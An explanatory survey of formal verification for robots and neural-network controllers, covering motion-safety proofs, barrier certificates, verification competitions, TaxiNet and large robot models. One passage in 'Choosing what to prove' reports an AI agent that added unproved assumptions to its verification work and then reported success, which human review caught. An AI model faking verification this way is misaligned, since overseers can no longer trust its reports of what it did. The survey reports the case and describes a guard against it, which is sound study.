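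| Passive orientation | While moving, it avoids whatever it could see when it chose its path, and it can stop within the area it saw | They have a known maximum speed, and those outside its view keep clear of it |

A robot that stops directly in front of a forklift truck can satisfy passive safety, even if the driver has no time to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but needs more space. If an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second takes half a second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another metre before stopping, so the required gap in the example grows from 2.34 to 3.34 metres.

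The proofs also assume that the robot's brakes deliver at least the stated power and that its controller never takes longer than the stated period to react. The basic versions assume perfect measurements, but Mitsch and colleagues also proved passive safety for a robot whose measured position or speed may be wrong by up to a known amount. For position, the required gap grows by that amount.

Driving in curves makes the mathematics harder because the robot's position involves sines and cosines, and arithmetic with these functions is undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this by storing the robot's direction in two extra variables. They also use differential invariants, which a prover can check from the rates of change without solving the equations of motion.

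Some of their simplifications make the robot more cautious than necessary. The basic model requires the same clearance in every direction, even if the robot is moving in a small circle. In one of their examples, a robot travels 4 metres in a control period by going twice round a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. It is never more than about 0.64 metres from where it started, but the clearance required by the basic model includes all 4 metres. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another version that can measure the obstacle's distance from the robot's path instead.

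More cautious rules also make the robot slower. With a control period of 0.05 seconds and the same acceleration and braking as before, the static rule lets the robot pass 25 cm from a door frame at 0.61 metres per second. If an obstacle at that distance could approach at 1 metre per second, the passive rule would limit the robot to just under 0.13 metres per second.

A robot that never moved would satisfy all four versions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can make progress. For example, it can cross a junction if other traffic keeps moving at some minimum speed. Without that condition the theorem would be false, because an obstacle could stop in the junction and never leave.

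KeYmaera completed 85% of the proof steps automatically. Most of the remaining steps were simple arithmetic, but people also had to supply the crucial invariants, so less than 85% of the intellectual work was automatic.

The theorems concern a model of the algorithm and the robot's motion. Mitsch and colleagues note that another team used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, but argued only informally about the physical motion. The two results complement each other, though neither shows that a particular robot's brakes work. A run-time monitor can check whether the robot's behaviour still matches the model.

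### When the brakes or the ground change

The stopping-distance argument treats the braking power b as fixed, but a slippery floor would reduce it. Mitsch and colleagues extended the proof by multiplying the robot's acceleration and braking by a factor that can change at every control period but never falls below a known minimum.

If the minimum is one half, the robot may accelerate fully and then brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. From 1.2 metres per second it would take 2.4 seconds to stop, and the required gap for an approaching obstacle would rise from 2.34 to 4.26 metres.

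The proof doesn't depend on why the factor changes or how the controller responds. An adaptive controller could retune itself continually and still be safe, as long as it accelerates or changes course only when the gap is large enough and otherwise brakes. The drawback is that the robot always keeps the gap it would need on the worst permitted floor. Engineers can use a smaller gap if they know the braking power on the present surface, but safety then depends on that figure being correct. If the theorem assumes that at least half the braking power remains, it doesn't apply on spilled oil that leaves only a quarter.

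Luckcuck lists robustness to such variation among the established checks for feedback controllers. Engineers should also validate the model against the real world and check any simplifications they made when implementing the controller.

### Barrier certificates

Another way to prove that a system stays out of danger is to find a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a number. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and wherever B is exactly zero, the motion must increase it. For the system to become unsafe, B would have to drop from zero to a negative value, which the last condition rules out. An engineer can therefore prove that infinitely many paths are safe by checking these inequalities, without calculating any of the paths.

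*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two changing quantities, x₁ and x₂. The system starts within 0.6 of the point (0, 0), and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The certificate is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). This circle encloses all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones. Under the chosen control rule, B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, so the system can never leave it.

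Checking this certificate is much easier than finding one. Many systems have more quantities and more complicated motion. Researchers also use barrier certificates for neural-network controllers.

### Controllers derived from temporal logic

The proofs so far concern how a robot moves. Formal synthesis can produce a controller from a temporal-logic formula for where the robot should go. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

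□◇office1 ∧ □◇office2 ∧ □(busy → ¬conference) ∧ ◇break

□◇ means "always eventually", so the robot must visit each office again and again. The controller has to satisfy the formula whatever the surroundings do, as long as the stated assumptions hold, and sometimes no controller can do this. If the only way to the second office were through the conference room and a meeting could last forever, the engineer would have to relax the requirement or assume that meetings end.

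Luckcuck and colleagues list a study that used this approach to generate the behaviour of a driverless car in a town. Mitsch and colleagues describe another, by Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit (2012), in which a robot explores a building without a complete map. Whenever the robot discovers something new, the software derives a new controller but keeps the record of finished tasks, so the robot still carries out an instruction such as visiting every room.

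That guarantee does not cover collisions, and it assumes that the robot can carry out each step of the plan. Mitsch and colleagues proved a theorem that helps justify this assumption. On a straight path without obstacles, their robot can reach a waypoint and stop within a set distance of it if it approaches slowly enough. A planner can then build a route from such segments.

### Proofs written by AI systems

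Large language models are well suited to this work because a separate program can check the proofs and invariants they propose, so nobody has to trust the models themselves. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof.

Kabra and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a successor to the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used. The model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X reports where the proof fails, and the model summarises what it has learned and tries again. They tested this method on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically, including a train with air brakes and a cooling system for a nuclear plant. The model proved all five, each within a budget of $24. A human expert had taken three days to prove the cooling system's theorem by hand, while the model took 47 minutes and cost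 about $7. Without the summaries, it proved only two of the five.

They also asked the model to work out which control choices are safe, rather than prove that given choices are safe. It succeeded on four of the five, for no more than $10 each.

Cao and colleagues used a language model to propose barrier certificates and similar functions for 105 mathematical systems. Automatic solvers checked the easier conditions, and the model wrote proofs of the others in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step. In the example with the circle, the solvers confirmed three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which contains a cosine. The model proved it in Lean on its third attempt.

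The method verified 81 of the 105 systems. It verified 40 of the 51 that at least one of five earlier tools could handle. Those tools together verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues removed allowances such as small numerical tolerances. The systems are benchmark equations, not complete robots, but they include the kinds of motion that make robot control hard to analyse.

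Some properties of ordinary program code can also be proved. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a programming language for high-integrity systems. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. The work took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand, according to a rough estimate from one comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's time. For most of the software, the proofs ruled out only run-time errors such as overflows, and did not show that the program computed the right result.

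### Choosing what to prove

As proofs take less work, the specification becomes the main difficulty. *Pre-QED* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years, and argues that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

In one program from Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the mistake appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted messages with independent software. In another case, an agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success, which human review caught. Cao and colleagues guard against this by keeping the statement to be proved fixed and rejecting any proof with gaps or extra assumptions.

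AI systems can also draft specifications, but less dependably. *LiveFMBench* (2026) found that they still fail to produce correct ones, often in subtle ways such as leaving out a necessary condition. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026), which introduces a library of basic stability theorems, warns that even a slight change to a definition can make a false statement provable.

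For the ground robot, somebody has to choose between passive and passive friendly safety, and then set a maximum speed for obstacles. In the stopping-distance example, a limit of 1 metre per second requires a gap of 2.34 metres. If people may run towards the robot at 3 metres per second, it needs a gap of 5.14 metres and might hardly be able to move in a busy corridor. The theorem holds for either speed limit, so choosing between them requires finding out how fast people move there, and a better prover can't help with that.

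## What can be proved about a small trained neural network?

Engineers can prove things about a neural network's outputs even though it contains no rules to read. Once trained, the network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, which a program can analyse. Such proofs are now routine for small networks, but most concern a single output, and a robot's safety depends on thousands of outputs in a row.

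### The verification question

To verify a network, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then checks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. For a network that controls a robot's speed, the region might be every situation in which an obstacle is less than 1 metre away, and the forbidden outputs might be all positive accelerations. An input that produces a forbidden output is a counterexample. If there is none, the network never produces a forbidden output for any input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

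Gross and colleagues could try every input, because their small transformers received four whole numbers. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so the proof has to cover many inputs at once.

Many networks are built from ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results to a constant. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs the total; otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. If an engineer knows which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check, but different inputs switch on different units.

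### Bounds and cases

One example is the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is between 0 and 2. The aim is to prove that its output is never negative.

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit's output and uses these ranges to calculate later ones. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, the second unit outputs between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The −1 comes from combining the first unit's output at x = 0 with the second unit's output at x = 2, and x can't have both values at once.

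Case splitting removes the problem. The second unit switches on at x = 1, so the engineer treats the two sides separately.

| x | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, which is between 0 and 1 |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The output is always between 0 and 1, so it is never negative.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A program can record two straight lines that bound a unit's output from above and below, instead of a range. For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between x − 1 and x/2, and the first unit outputs x. So f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1. This gives the exact range of 0 to 1 without splitting into cases.

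Verifying most networks requires both techniques. A program calculates linear bounds, splits the problem if they are too loose, and repeats this on each part. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools seem to have converged on running this approach on graphics processors. Several tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof.

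### Why the problem is hard

In the example, bounds alone show that the first unit is on for every x above 0, so only the second needs a split. If n units remain undecided, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, the same exponential growth that causes state explosion. For 300 undecided units, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many combinations are impossible, and good bounds can rule out many others at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth for every network.

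The problem is NP-complete, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). It belongs to a large family of problems that are equally hard in a precise sense, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case. Another is 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all.

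An engineer can turn any such puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A unit that calculates ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. A few more units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some permitted input gives a total of zero failures. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

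This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are easier. The annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### Networks that keep aircraft apart

The best-known early study, by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, examined ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the distance and angle between two aircraft, their relative heading and their speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for gentle or sharp turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

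The study's ten properties describe what the networks should do in particular kinds of encounter. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Competitors now use these networks as a standard test. They check four of the properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools completed all 186 in 2025, and three did in 2026. They proved that the property holds in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter, so an aviation expert can judge whether the network's advice is dangerous or the property is too strict.

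In 2026 the competition added 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks, each requiring an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools found violations of all 50. A network can therefore satisfy many of its safety rules and still respond unevenly to small changes, which matters if pilots or other software expect smooth behaviour.

### What the tools can do now

In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. In 2025 it settled 2,575 of 2,699, or 95%. The organisers added harder problems for 2026, so the slight fall doesn't mean that the tool got worse.

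| Kind of property | Example | Settled by the winner in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | ACAS Xu's turning advice | 186 of 186 |
| Output stays in an expected range | Remaining life of an aircraft component | 62 of 62 |
| Stability | Controller for a simplified drone | 80 of 80 |
| Safe states stay safe | Safety certificates for several control tasks | 12 of 12 |
| Small input changes don't alter the answer | Sorting small pictures into 100 categories | 160 of 200 |

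The overall percentage overstates how well the tools perform. Almost a third of the problems concern two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and without those problems the winner's score falls to 91%. The participants also vote on which problems count towards the main score, and many adjust their tools to particular sets of problems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel of a picture to change, which leaves few units undecided. The drone controller has 275 parameters, but only two tools could prove any of its stability properties. Difficulty depends more on how many units can switch on or off within the region and how tightly the tool can bound them.

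One of those two tools, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no wrong answers and came second overall. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. AI is reducing the work needed for verification, as it did with the AI-written proofs about motion control. Here it wrote the verifier itself, which makes it more important to be able to check a verifier's answers.

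### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The organisers of the 2025 competition therefore included 50 properties that they knew to be false, with counterexamples that ordinary searches would probably miss. One tool reported 18 of them as proved, and another 12. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from one established tool in 2026, 58 from another and one from the winner.

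Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Processors may add a network's numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

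Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, first accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly on the organisers' machine, then allowing an error of one in a million. The second method raised one tool's count of wrong answers from 2 to 20. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software versions used for checking. A counterexample that works only within a small tolerance now incurs no penalty, but it can't refute another tool's proof. These rules make the scoring fair, but they don't establish what the network will do on a particular robot's processor.

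Engineers can instead analyse the code that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in this code. It provides 912 test problems written in the programming language C, including whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight general software verifiers. The largest of these networks is far smaller than the largest in the competition, but it has 13 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network.

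Another safeguard is to make the verifier write out its proof for a simpler program to check. In the two-unit example, the output for x between 0 and 1 is x, so a negative output would require x < 0, which contradicts x ≥ 0. Proofs about larger networks need many such contradictions, each a combination of inequalities that a checker can confirm by arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built such a checker and proved it sound. An engineer who uses it doesn't have to trust the much larger verifier. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, but they don't yet.

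### From one output to a whole journey

A network can satisfy a sensible property at every step and still steer a robot badly, because each output affects the next input. Suppose a robot is x metres to the right of a line it should follow, and its network moves it 2.5x metres to the left at each step. An engineer could prove that the network always steers towards the line. But a robot that starts 1 metre to the right ends up 1.5 metres to the left, then 2.25 metres to the right, and gets further from the line with each step.

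Closed-loop reachability applies over-approximation, as used for ordinary motion control, to the network and the robot's motion together. It starts with the set of all permitted starting states and bounds the network's output for that set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a region containing every state the robot could reach before the network's next output. That region becomes the next set of inputs. Any overestimate in one region carries over to the next step, so the regions can grow until they are useless.

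Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on 12 problems of this kind.

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind another car | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows suddenly | Four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Drone with four rotors | Settle near a target height within 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Mobile robot, standard training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 135 s and 412 s |
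| Mobile robot, robust training | As above | Four tools proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Docking spacecraft | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool proved it |

The mobile robot's two controllers are the same size, but developers trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single ones. This cut one tool's verification time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Engineers can therefore make a network much easier to verify by choosing a suitable training method.

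The docking controller seems to work in simulation, but the regions computed by one tool grew until it could prove nothing. Another tool succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, whose formula is non-linear. None of the 12 problems uses a controller with more than about a thousand units, so closed-loop proofs cover far smaller networks than proofs about single outputs do.

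Another of the problems, VerticalCAS, also concerns aircraft collision avoidance, but follows the encounter over time. An aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below. Every second, one of nine small networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Assuming the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved that this holds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, only the slowest of these descents is safe. Each result took less than half a second to compute.

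The networks did not cause all of those violations. At 28.5 feet per second, even the hardest permitted pull-up, started at once, leaves the aircraft less than 98 feet apart after two seconds, so no advice could have met the requirement. The requirement also ignores horizontal distance, although the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from passing each other when the ten seconds end. A counterexample in a closed loop may therefore result from a fault in the network, the starting conditions or the requirement, and an engineer has to work out which.

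The result can also depend on timing. In a pendulum-balancing problem, three tools modelled the network as updating its output 20 times a second and proved that it works as a controller. The fourth modelled the updates as continuous and found that the same network fails. An engineer has to verify the network at the update rate the robot will use.

These proofs also cover only a few seconds. A proof for unlimited time needs something like the barrier certificates used for ordinary controllers. Developers can train a second network to act as the certificate and check it with a network verifier. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 problems of this kind, but half of the certificates were wrong.

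### Turning a network into a readable program

None of these methods explains a network to a person. An engineer who wants an explanation can try to replace the network with a short program or a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The two-unit network translates exactly to "if x is less than 1, output x; otherwise output 1", and the two branches are the two cases from the proof. A larger network could need up to 2ⁿ branches, one for each case, which would be too many for anyone to read.

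Researchers therefore usually settle for an approximation, training a small decision tree to imitate the network. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations that arise, and retrains the tree on those actions. It gives most weight to situations in which a wrong action would have serious consequences. The tree is easier to read and verify, but it may perform worse than the network, and a proof about the tree need not apply to the network.

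For example, this tree approximates the two-unit network:

- If x is less than 0.5, output 0.25.
- If x is at least 0.5 but less than 1, output 0.75.
- Otherwise, output 1.

The tree never outputs less than 0.25, but the network outputs 0 when x is 0, so a proof of the tree's minimum output does not hold for the network. One solution is to run the tree on the robot and discard the network. The other is to prove a limit on how far their outputs can differ. Here they never differ by more than 0.25, so the network's output is at least 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

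More recent work applies the second solution to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers approximated the network with linear formulas, each covering a different region within a margin of error. The competition's tools then checked whether the network stays within those margins. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 checks, proving 59 and finding one violation. Engineers can use the formulas in place of the network wherever the margin holds, but the region with the violation needs a wider margin or a better formula.

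Linear formulas are easier to analyse than a network, but not necessarily easy to understand. A tree or formula is readable only if its inputs mean something to a person, as distance, angle and speed do. A rule about the brightness of one pixel in a camera image would be just as short but would explain almost nothing.

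## How far can cameras and large robot models be inspected?

Most of the networks in the proofs so far receive a few named quantities, such as distance and speed. A camera instead supplies thousands of brightness values, which creates two obstacles to proof. First, nobody can specify in terms of pixels what the network should recognise. Second, the networks that handle images and instructions for modern robots are far larger than those that verifiers can analyse. Faster verifiers would help only with the second problem.

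### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network reports a pedestrian whenever one is in the picture. The report is easy to formalise because it is the network's output. But the proof also needs a formula for which brightness values make a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Such a formula could detect pedestrians without the network. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) lists this difficulty among the main challenges for assuring learned components.

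Engineers usually prove a different property, called local robustness. They take one picture x₀ and a small limit ε, and prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Local robustness is useful against sensor noise and some kinds of deliberate tampering.

It falls well short of the property the engineer wanted. If the network misses the pedestrian in x₀, a successful proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in all the neighbouring pictures. The neighbourhood is also tiny. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.02, and a pedestrian in a dark coat (0.1) stands in front of a bright wall (0.9). If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 0.8, 40 times the limit, so a proof about one video frame doesn't cover the next.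 Raising ε to 0.8 wouldn't help, because the neighbourhood would then include pictures of an empty street.

### The sonar of an underwater vehicle

The same substitution took place in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its test cases was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable along the seabed and avoids obstacles. The vehicle's sonar slowly builds up an image, and a neural network labels each point of it, for instance as pipe or obstacle, a task called semantic segmentation. Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University worked on the vehicle with the defence company Northrop Grumman. Johnson shows a network that takes inputs of 100 by 512 points, so it must produce 51,200 labels.

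*Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability* (2021) measures robustness as the percentage of output pixels whose label provably stays the same when the input changes slightly. A score of 95% on the sonar network would leave 2,560 pixels unproved, which would matter much more if they were clustered on an obstacle than if they were scattered over empty seabed. The score also doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

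*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* states that researchers verified the vehicle's segmentation networks and parts of the whole control loop, but it gives no figures for this case. The 2021 paper found that segmentation networks are easier to verify if designers use fewer ReLU layers and choose certain methods of shrinking and enlarging the picture. This advice is useful, but the paper's test data were pictures of handwritten digits, which are much cleaner than sonar images. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, a 2024 review, says that verification tools are still designed mainly for classifying whole pictures, and that sonar adds further uncertainties.

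### TaxiNet: replacing the camera with a table

A more ambitious approach is to prove something about the whole machine without analysing the pictures. The best-studied example is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network has 24 layers and receives colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

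Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied two requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. They divided positions into five ranges and headings into three. They ran the network on 11,108 pictures for which the true position was known, and counted how often it gave each answer.

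| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table and a similar one for position replace both the camera and the network, leaving a small system of states and probabilities that the model checker PRISM can analyse.

The aircraft can fail in two steps. Suppose it starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. The network correctly places it on the line (84.2%) but estimates that it is pointing left (30.4%), so the controller turns right. The chance of this is 0.842 × 0.304, or about 26%. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network wrongly places it on the line (33.9%) and again estimates that it is pointing left (10.7%), the controller turns further right and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees. The chance of this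 second mistake is about 3.6%, so the chance of the whole sequence is just under 1%. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

The table depends only on the number of possible answers, so the method would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters. It also avoids the specification problem, because the correct answer is a position that somebody can measure, and nobody has to write a formula describing what a centre line looks like.

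However, the proof is about the table, which comes from testing. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their pictures are a representative, independent sample of what the aircraft's camera will capture, and that conditions don't change. They also tried to calculate how far off the error probabilities might be because the sample is finite, but the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours.

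### The same aircraft in the dark

A later study shows how much depends on the assumed conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They made a separate table for each condition. Assuming the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight, they calculated the worst-case probability that it would stray too far from the line during two stretches of 20 steps.

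| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table from all the pictures | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the danger about tenfold in good light and badly understates it in the dark. The mathematics in every row is correct, but an engineer who had only the last row would have a proof about a mixture of conditions that the aircraft never meets. Separate tables solve this for light, but only because someone recognised that light mattered. Rain, snow and worn paint might each need a table too.

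### Letting the network be wrong in any way

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoid probabilities by assuming the worst. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, they let the estimates take any value, then automatically worked out which ones keep the aircraft safe. With perfect estimates, their model of the controller and aircraft never reaches an error.

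In their simplest version there are three positions and three headings, so the network has nine possible answers. If the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right, three of the nine are safe:

- near the line and pointing right
- right of the line and pointing straight
- right of the line and pointing right

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, which is what the aircraft needs. The other six lead to an error.

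This specification states which estimates the network may give when the aircraft is in a given position, which is more sensible than demanding perfect accuracy. Proving that the network meets it would still require a description of every picture the camera could take from that position, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible. They suggest using the specification to train and test the network, or to monitor its estimates during operation. Such a monitor would keep the aircraft safe by stopping it, but in their simulations the probability of a stop approached 100% as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

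Between these extremes, an engineer can assume that the estimates are never wrong by more than a stated amount. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates the starting positions from which a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway even with the worst errors such a limit allows. The set of safe starting positions shrinks as the assumed limit grows. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues object that fixed error limits and known distributions are too rigid for the varied conditions in which such machines operate.

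### Modelling the camera itself

The most direct approach includes the real network in the proof and replaces only the camera. Engineers train a second network to generate the image the camera would capture from a given position, then verify the two networks together. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated car that has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle.

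In their version, the drawing network receives the car's distance and speed together with a few physical quantities, such as the lighting, each within a set range. A proof then covers every picture the network can draw under those conditions. This is a big improvement on proofs about small pixel changes, because people can understand a condition like "any lighting between these two levels".

They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They first used greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and an earlier drawing network. They proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. The best previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With colour pictures and their own drawing network, they settled over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

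Those colour results use a simple perception network. The original benchmark has a larger one built on attention, which verifiers handle poorly. Attention is the mechanism behind language models, and it compares every part of the input with every other part.

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved in about 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
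| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Original, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The network that measures distance most accurately is the hardest to verify, so a developer who insisted on a proof might end up with a car that measures distance less accurately. The guarantee also applies only to pictures from the drawing network, which Akinwande and colleagues trained on simulated pictures. They say that no formal guarantee connects this network to the camera it replaces, so the reality gap also affects the model of the camera.

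All these methods also require a scene that a few numbers can describe. A distance and an angle are enough for a taxiway, and a distance and a speed are enough for the braking test. Describing a street with pedestrians would require numbers for every person's position, posture and clothing, and for everything that might hide a person from view.

### How a vision-language-action model produces an action

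The largest robot networks don't estimate a distance and pass it to a controller. A vision-language-action model receives camera pictures, an instruction such as "fold the towel" and the current position of the robot's joints, and it produces the movements directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back to Move Forward*, describe a common design called flow matching, which works as follows:

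1. A vision-language network converts the pictures and the instruction into a long list of numbers, K.
2. The program draws random numbers x₀, one for each movement in a short sequence called an action chunk.
3. A second network, the action expert, calculates from K and the current numbers how fast each number should change. The program changes them accordingly and repeats this N times.
4. The robot carries out the resulting chunk, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

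Each repetition applies the formula

x_next = x + (1/N) × v(x, s, K)

where v is the action expert's output and s is the fraction of the process already completed. For example, if one joint's number starts at −0.5, N is 5 and the expert's output is 1 each time, the number rises by 0.2 per repetition and ends at 0.5. Another random start may end elsewhere, so the same picture and instruction can lead to different movements.

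A proof about one chunk would have to cover a range of pictures, all the random starting points and N passes through the action expert, and its overestimates would accumulate from pass to pass. A proof about a whole task would have to repeat this for dozens of chunks. It would also need a specification of the task, which is hard to write because defining a folded towel in pixels is no easier than defining a pedestrian.

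### The difference in size

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters. π0, a flow-matching model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced the same year, has about 3.3 billion.

| Network | Parameters | Extent of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu aircraft network | 13,000 | Single outputs, over wide ranges of encounters |
| Attention network for braking | 1.73 million | A whole braking manoeuvre, from 10 of 10,000 cells |
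| Largest in the 2026 verification competition | 138 million | Single outputs, in some cases with only one pixel changing |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | None comparable |
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | None comparable |

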